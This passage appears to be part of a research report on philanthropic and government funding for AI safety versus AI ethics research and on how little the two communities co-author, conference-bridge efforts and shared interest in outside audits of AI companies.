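Foundations used to send more of their money for work on present harms to universities. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative gave 62 per cent of its grants to the two centres at Harvard and MIT that ran it. Federal money mattered even more. If NSF was spending close to $16 million a year on fairness before 2023, it may have given universities as much for this work as all of Humanity AI's members will now. The 2025 cancellations could therefore damage academic research on bias more than their small share of NSF's budget suggests.

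### Why the totals disagree

Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025, while Manifund puts the foundation's total at $409 million, mainly because the two counted different grants. Manifund added up the published grants of two funds, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. The foundation counted grants for technical safety, security and field-building, wherever they appear in its database.

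The two totals overlap, but neither simply contains the other. The $351 million exceeds the total listed under the first fund, so it must include grants that Manifund found in the second fund or did not find at all. The $409 million may include work on policy or other catastrophic risks that the foundation left out. Adding the two totals would count most of the money twice, and subtracting one from the other would not give the budget for any particular area of work.

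The database also changes. The 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. Manifund would have got $421 million if it had done its sum two weeks earlier.

Forecasts for the other funders are even less certain. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, so its total is money that other people give. An earlier version of Manifund's bulletin estimated $354 million for 2026 by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The estimate in the November version is $200 million. The bulletin's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also an estimate, and the foundation's programme covers AI's effects on young people, so part of that sum may belong in the present-harms column.

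Money that passes through several funders can be counted more than once. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million, and BlueDot has since made $9.15 million in small grants. Manifund's list includes both amounts, so the total for 13 funders counts some of this money twice. Manifund warns about such overlaps but says they should not change the overall picture much. That seems right, since the overlaps it identifies come to tens of millions of dollars out of a total of $1.85 billion.

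Mixing lists of donors with lists of recipients is a more serious mistake, because it can count the same money more than once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to an independent safety laboratory from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET, among others. All of that money could already be in the donors' totals. The part from CSET might be counted three times, because Open Philanthropy gave CSET its founding grant.

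Humanity AI invites the same error, since anyone who adds the pooled fund's $18 million to the $500 million pledge has counted it twice.

### Governments and private donors

Some people who track grants for long-term safety believe that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023, and this is correct for announcements in that one year. Britain promised £100 million, about $125 million, for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and NSF opened its $20 million programme. Open Philanthropy gave the field about $46 million that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $33 million across all its causes.

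Government programmes that began from 2023 to 2025 in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union come to roughly $340 million at their full budgets. Coefficient Giving committed more over the same three years, about $565 million, with $46 million in 2023, $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds up to $109 million.

Governments lead for the whole period only if the tally omits most of Coefficient Giving's recent grants. These grants are easy to miss because the foundation did not publish its totals for 2024 and 2025 until September 2026, and its public database still lacked the Resolution grant in November.

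The $340 million is also a high estimate of government funding. It includes budgets that will take years to spend, and some of that money pays officials to test models rather than funding outside research. It also counts all of the Alignment Project, although companies and charities supply part of the money. But the British institute's budget has grown to about $80 million a year, so its spending from 2023 to 2025 may have exceeded the original £100 million. Including the excess might add $50 million to the government total, too little to change the order. The billion dollars expected from Coefficient Giving in 2026 will widen the gap.

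Governments divide their money more evenly between the two fields. Britain's two largest programmes for long-term safety, Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project, total £86 million. This is less than twice the total for its two on present harms, Responsible AI UK and BRAID, which is about £47 million.

### Whether safety took money from present harms

No large private donor's grants for present-harms research fell as its grants for safety research rose. If safety research had taken money from present-harms research, at least one funder's records should show that pattern.

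The two fields had mostly different donors from the start. Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, Musk and Bankman-Fried paid for most of the early growth in long-term safety. DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League got their money from foundations such as Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller. The Chronicle of Philanthropy was already describing two separate groups of funders in 2023. Ford and MacArthur later joined Humanity AI rather than moving to long-term safety.

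The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative is a better test because its money ran out in 2022, just before the public alarm about extinction, so its four donors could have switched to long-term safety. The Knight Foundation, which had given it $5 million, promised $30 million for the new institute at Georgetown. Omidyar's network, which had given $10 million through Luminate, joined Humanity AI. Both stayed with present harms. Hoffman and the Hewlett Foundation are harder to trace, so the test is incomplete.

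A few grants went from funders in one field to work in the other. The Initiative gave $250,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, about 1 per cent of what it awarded. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, helped pay for the companies' AI Safety Fund. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* also lists $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries to work on reducing AI's risks.

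The second of Packard's two grants, for $150,000, came from its budget for "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", which could have paid for research on biased policing instead. This is about the closest thing to diversion in the private records, but nothing indicates that Packard cut another grant to make room for it. The sum is also very small next to Humanity AI's $100 million a year.

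Some money from funders of long-term safety has also gone to work on bias and harm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track directed $8 million in 2026, up from $1.8 million the year before, though "fairness" covers more than research on bias, and the track has also supported groups that work on long-term safety.

Public money is harder to interpret because one agency often pays for both fields. NSF's fairness programme with Amazon ended after three years, and in 2023 the agency opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with help from Open Philanthropy. NSF had planned from early on to move fairness into its general computing budget after the third year, so the new programme did not cause the old one to end, though the timing could suggest it did. The cancellations of 2025 are not evidence that safety replaced fairness either. The administration was attacking research it associated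 with diversity and misinformation, and its reasons did not depend on concern about extinction.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest example of a shift in funding. Its first grants were partly for work on present harms and its later ones mainly for long-term safety, so bias researchers lost a possible source of money. Responsible AI UK and BRAID kept their budgets, so this was a change in what one institute funds, not a transfer of money out of the whole field.

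Researchers' time may be easier to divert than donors' money. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $863,143 for a project under Arvind Narayanan, a leading fairness scholar who wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt. The grant pays for a test of how well AI systems can do AI research, which matters mainly to people who worry about rapid progress. It took no money from funders of work on present harms, but Narayanan will spend some of his time on the project. He may well have wanted to do the work anyway.

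Grant records also cannot be used to identify donors who would have funded work on present harms if they had never heard about the risk of extinction from AI. For example, a newly rich engineer who gives $5 million to alignment research in 2026 has no earlier grants to compare it with. Researchers would have to ask such donors what else they considered, and nobody seems to have done so.

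## How often the two communities work together

The two fields have mostly separate donors, and their researchers seldom write papers together. The best-known evidence is a December 2025 co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field. The separation is real, but some of their most striking numbers would be much the same if they had labelled the researchers at random.

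### How the study sorted papers and people

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three cover ethics or security. They then narrowed down and scored the papers:

1. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "hate speech". At least one term appeared in 11,831 papers.
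2. A language model read each title and abstract and kept the 6,442 papers whose main subject was AI safety or AI ethics.
3. For each remaining paper, they divided the number of safety terms by the total number of safety and ethics terms.

Each paper's score is the proportion of safety terms among the safety and ethics terms in its abstract. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure" safety, 0 makes it "pure" ethics, and anything in between makes it mixed. For example, an abstract containing "jailbreaking", "red teaming", "guardrails" and "hate speech" scores 0.75, because the first three are safety terms. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers were mixed. Authors get a label in the same way, from the scores of all their papers.

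The selection seems reliable. Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions, and they agreed with 109 and 113 of them.

The scoring is cruder. A paper that matches only one term counts as pure, so a study of a biased hiring model could devote half its pages to interpretability and still count as pure ethics. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions validating its results may wrongly count as mixed. Nobody seems to have measured which mistake is more common.

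### Four in five collaborations

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors, out of 20,690, who had more than one paper. They linked any two who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the share of links that join people of the same group. It was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

These three percentages mean that of every 100 links counted, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. That leaves no links for mixed authors, although they make up 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors.

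Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 per cent as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field. This can't be right under their own definition, which says that an exclusive safety author has never written a paper with an ethics term in it, and an exclusive ethics author has never written one with a safety term. Every paper in the study contains at least one of these terms, so the two kinds of author could never have written a paper together, and homophily would have to be 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller must have used a looser definition when they counted the links, perhaps assigning each mixed author to the field they leaned towards, but they do not explain it.

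The position of the line matters because it determines how the study treats half of the authors it covers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that dividing people into two camps misdescribes the debate. The large number of mixed authors gives their argument some support, though one stray keyword is enough to classify a prolific author as mixed.

The two fields are still more separate than chance would make them. If the groups are of similar size, about half of all links would stay within a group at random, but the actual figure is 83 per cent. Almost any two specialities would also look separate by this measure, because people write papers with colleagues who work on the same subject. A comparison with two neighbouring fields that are not thought to be in conflict, such as machine translation and speech recognition, would be more informative.

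Roytburg and Miller also measured the number of steps between authors, where each step links two people who wrote a paper together. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were connected within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5 per cent if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. The table shows the share of pairs connected within three, five and seven steps.

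| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author was more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Ethics researchers are evidently not a tight, closed group, which fits with how widely their posts are scattered across university departments. Within seven steps, cross-field and same-field pairs no longer showed a statistically significant difference in how likely they were to be connected.

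### A few well-connected people

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of shared papers linking each safety author to each ethics author. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1 per cent of these chains.

When they shuffled the labels, however, the top 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent. Only 1.7 percentage points therefore have anything to do with safety and ethics. The rest comes from the shape of the network. A few people write a great many papers with a great many colleagues, and most chains between any two groups will pass through them, much as most trips between small airports pass through a large one. For the top 1 per cent the difference is larger, 58.0 against 52.9 per cent, but still modest. (Roytburg and Miller repeat the claim in the version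 published in July 2026, where the abstract credits 5 per cent of papers with the connections. Their table ranks authors.)

After the study removed the 100 best-connected authors, chains between the two fields still existed, and the top 5 per cent of authors were on 81.8 per cent of them. The top 1 per cent were on none, but that group is only about 46 people, who were presumably among the 100 removed. The figure for the top 1 per cent is also zero in both of the study's random comparisons. *Closing the Gap*, a blog post about the study by bradleclerc, misreads the zero as meaning that the two fields had become completely disconnected.

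### Who mentions whom

Roytburg and Miller measured contact between the two communities by co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of influence. They acknowledge that this misses some exchange. For example, a safety researcher may read fairness papers every week and use their methods without ever meeting the people who wrote them.

Nobody seems to have counted citations between the two fields. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a citation study of research on AI bias, finds that general work on fairness relies heavily on its own founding papers. This suggests that some of the tendency to cite within one's own field is normal for specialised research and has little to do with the dispute over extinction risk.

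The nearest substitute for a direct measure of collaboration comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also used a language model to check whether each of the 3,536 papers they studied referred to the other field, even in a passing citation. About 40 per cent of safety papers did, compared with 25 per cent of ethics papers. Of the ethics papers that mentioned safety, 5.5 per cent were openly confrontational towards it, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that mentioned ethics.

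The figure for ethics may be too low because all the ethics papers in the sample came from two specialist conferences, FAccT and AIES. The sample leaves out the many ethics papers presented at big general conferences, where authors are more likely to come across safety research.

Of the 59 papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, 38 came from safety and 21 from ethics. Many were about human values, where each field needs the other's work. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow people's preferences, and ethics researchers have long asked whose preferences it should follow. None of the 59 dealt with robustness to attacks, although a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field did.

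These counts are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the language model was at first only fair to moderate. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not an independent check.

In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that the fields have more in common than the public dispute suggests, because most safety research is not about extinction. They searched two large databases of academic publications, added papers they found through influential safety papers, and then sorted the resulting 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with problems caused by noisy or unusual data, such as a classifier failing on blurred images. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers on existential risk.

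That result depends partly on the search. The terms included words beginning with "robust", which would pick up plenty of engineering unrelated to controlling advanced AI. The review also left out most preprints, where safety researchers at AI companies usually publish. The search ended in November 2023, and the field has changed a lot since then. By Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, the ten conferences they studied published 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. *AI Safety for Everyone* is still good evidence that safety engineering is older and broader than the debate about superintelligence.

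### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most deliberate attempt to bring the two communities together. It held its first conference at the OECD's Paris headquarters in February 2025. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. At the end, participants issued a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry (Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025)). The second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

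Some of the association's money comes from the long-term side. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a grant of $1.95 million in general support, which leaves the association free to choose its programme (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). But the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" rejected the institute's pause letter in 2023, and some critics of long-term safety may be reluctant to attend a conference the institute helps pay for.

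The best evidence on how well the meeting worked comes from Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through the 2026 conference, and interviewed 17 of them. One interviewee said the safety groups there "have money and presence". Another thought the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Two comments are weak evidence about a whole conference, but Roytburg and Miller similarly complained that IASEAI's call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

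In the survey, technical researchers collaborated with other disciplines significantly less often than those who study AI's social effects or its governance. People who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are probably more open to collaboration than colleagues who don't, so the average technical researcher may collaborate even less often.

The interviews suggest some practical reasons. Much research on present harms involves studying people, which is slow and expensive. One researcher lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which had an estimated cost of $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Supervisors can also influence what students work on. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look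 like ordinary AI research.

These obstacles would remain even if everyone stopped arguing about extinction. The academics who proposed truces between 2019 and 2021 mostly wanted the two communities to see that their goals overlapped. Several of the interviewees already believed this but lacked the time, money or contacts to act on it.

### Safety papers at ethics conferences

Safety researchers rarely publish at the conferences where present-harms researchers meet. Silva and Oduro found 63 safety papers among the 1,708 that FAccT and two similar conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. But their figures imply that 27 of the 63 appeared in 2025, raising the share of safety papers to about 6 per cent that year, from about 3 per cent over the previous five years.

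The three specialist conferences' share of ethics papers, by contrast, fell from 40 per cent in 2020–2022 to 32 per cent in 2023–2025. More of the two fields' work therefore appears at the same large conferences, but these have tens of thousands of papers, and researchers don't need to read outside their own subject.

The two fields share a conference but still work on largely separate problems. About one in nine of the 2,182 safety papers mentions harm to people or social groups, and that share has hardly changed since 2020. Only eight of the papers mention race.

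The clearest missed opportunity for joint work concerns safety measures that cause harm. Developers filter toxic language and train models to avoid it. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection found that these measures harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, for example when a filter mistakes their dialect for abuse. The researchers presented this as a finding about ethics, although the people who build the filters need it most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend conflicts between safeguards as one of the best subjects for joint research. Such research would suit both safety teams, who want filters that work, and fairness teams, who don't want filters to silence people.

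### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have had more success than conferences in getting the two communities to write together. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on AI's risks for policymakers. Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, both known for their work on present harms, contributed to the January 2025 edition, as did Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Its reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which work on AI's effects on society, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI.

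The two communities could work together on the report because contributors did not have to agree on priorities. An expert on bias could write about bias without accepting that machines might take over, and the authors could record their disagreements.

Roytburg and Miller say that international safety reports largely neglect bias and fairness. That seems too harsh on the 2025 edition, which lists bias among AI's malfunctions, alongside unreliability and loss of control. But about two weeks after it was published, British ministers said that the country's AI Safety Institute, which had helped run the report's secretariat, would not focus on bias.

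Companies have not acted on this part of the report either. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop a release. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. They found two exceptions among the frameworks that the 2026 edition of the report covers. NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

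### Outside scrutiny of companies

Both fields want people outside the AI companies to be able to examine the companies' systems. A bias audit like "Gender Shades" needs no special access, but a safety researcher looking for concealed goals would want to see inside the model, preferably before its release. A law that forced companies to give independent researchers access to their systems could help both fields, as could the compulsory data sharing that Yochai Benkler proposed in 2019.

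In practice this common interest has produced little joint work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among papers that seriously tried to connect the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from ethics did. Ethics researchers raised it more often when attacking safety research, in seven of 26 confrontational papers. The numbers are small, but they suggest that many present-harms researchers see outside scrutiny as a demand to make of the safety field rather than a shared cause.

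They have some reason to be wary, because a company could let in a few friendly testers, publish the results as proof that its model is safe, and keep everyone else out. An agreement on access would therefore have to specify who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors may publish what they find. How far company-sponsored research can be trusted depends on the same two things.

### Who pays for joint work

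In *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc blames funders for the shortage of joint research and imagines a researcher who wants to use interpretability, a safety method, to study how language models encode racial bias. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call did not list racial bias among its 21 topics, and Humanity AI's programme officers may not know how to assess a proposal about a model's internals. The researcher would have to play down half of the project when applying to either funder.

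This is plausible, especially since Humanity AI's open call excludes projects that are mainly research. But bradleclerc goes too far in concluding that essentially nobody funds such work, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track supported Angelina Wang's lab at Cornell with money from donors best known for long-term safety.

*AI Safety for Everyone* received money from funders of both communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh thank Schmidt Sciences, which regularly funds long-term safety research, and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, which also funds BRAID. The Schmidt money came through AI2050, so Kasirzadeh could apply without choosing between the two communities.

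A literature review by two people is cheap, however. Testing whether a new safety filter silences some groups of users would take engineers, access to a model, and perhaps several hundred paid participants. A team could ask a safety funder to pay for the engineering and a present-harms funder to pay for the study of users, but a rejection from either would stop the whole project.
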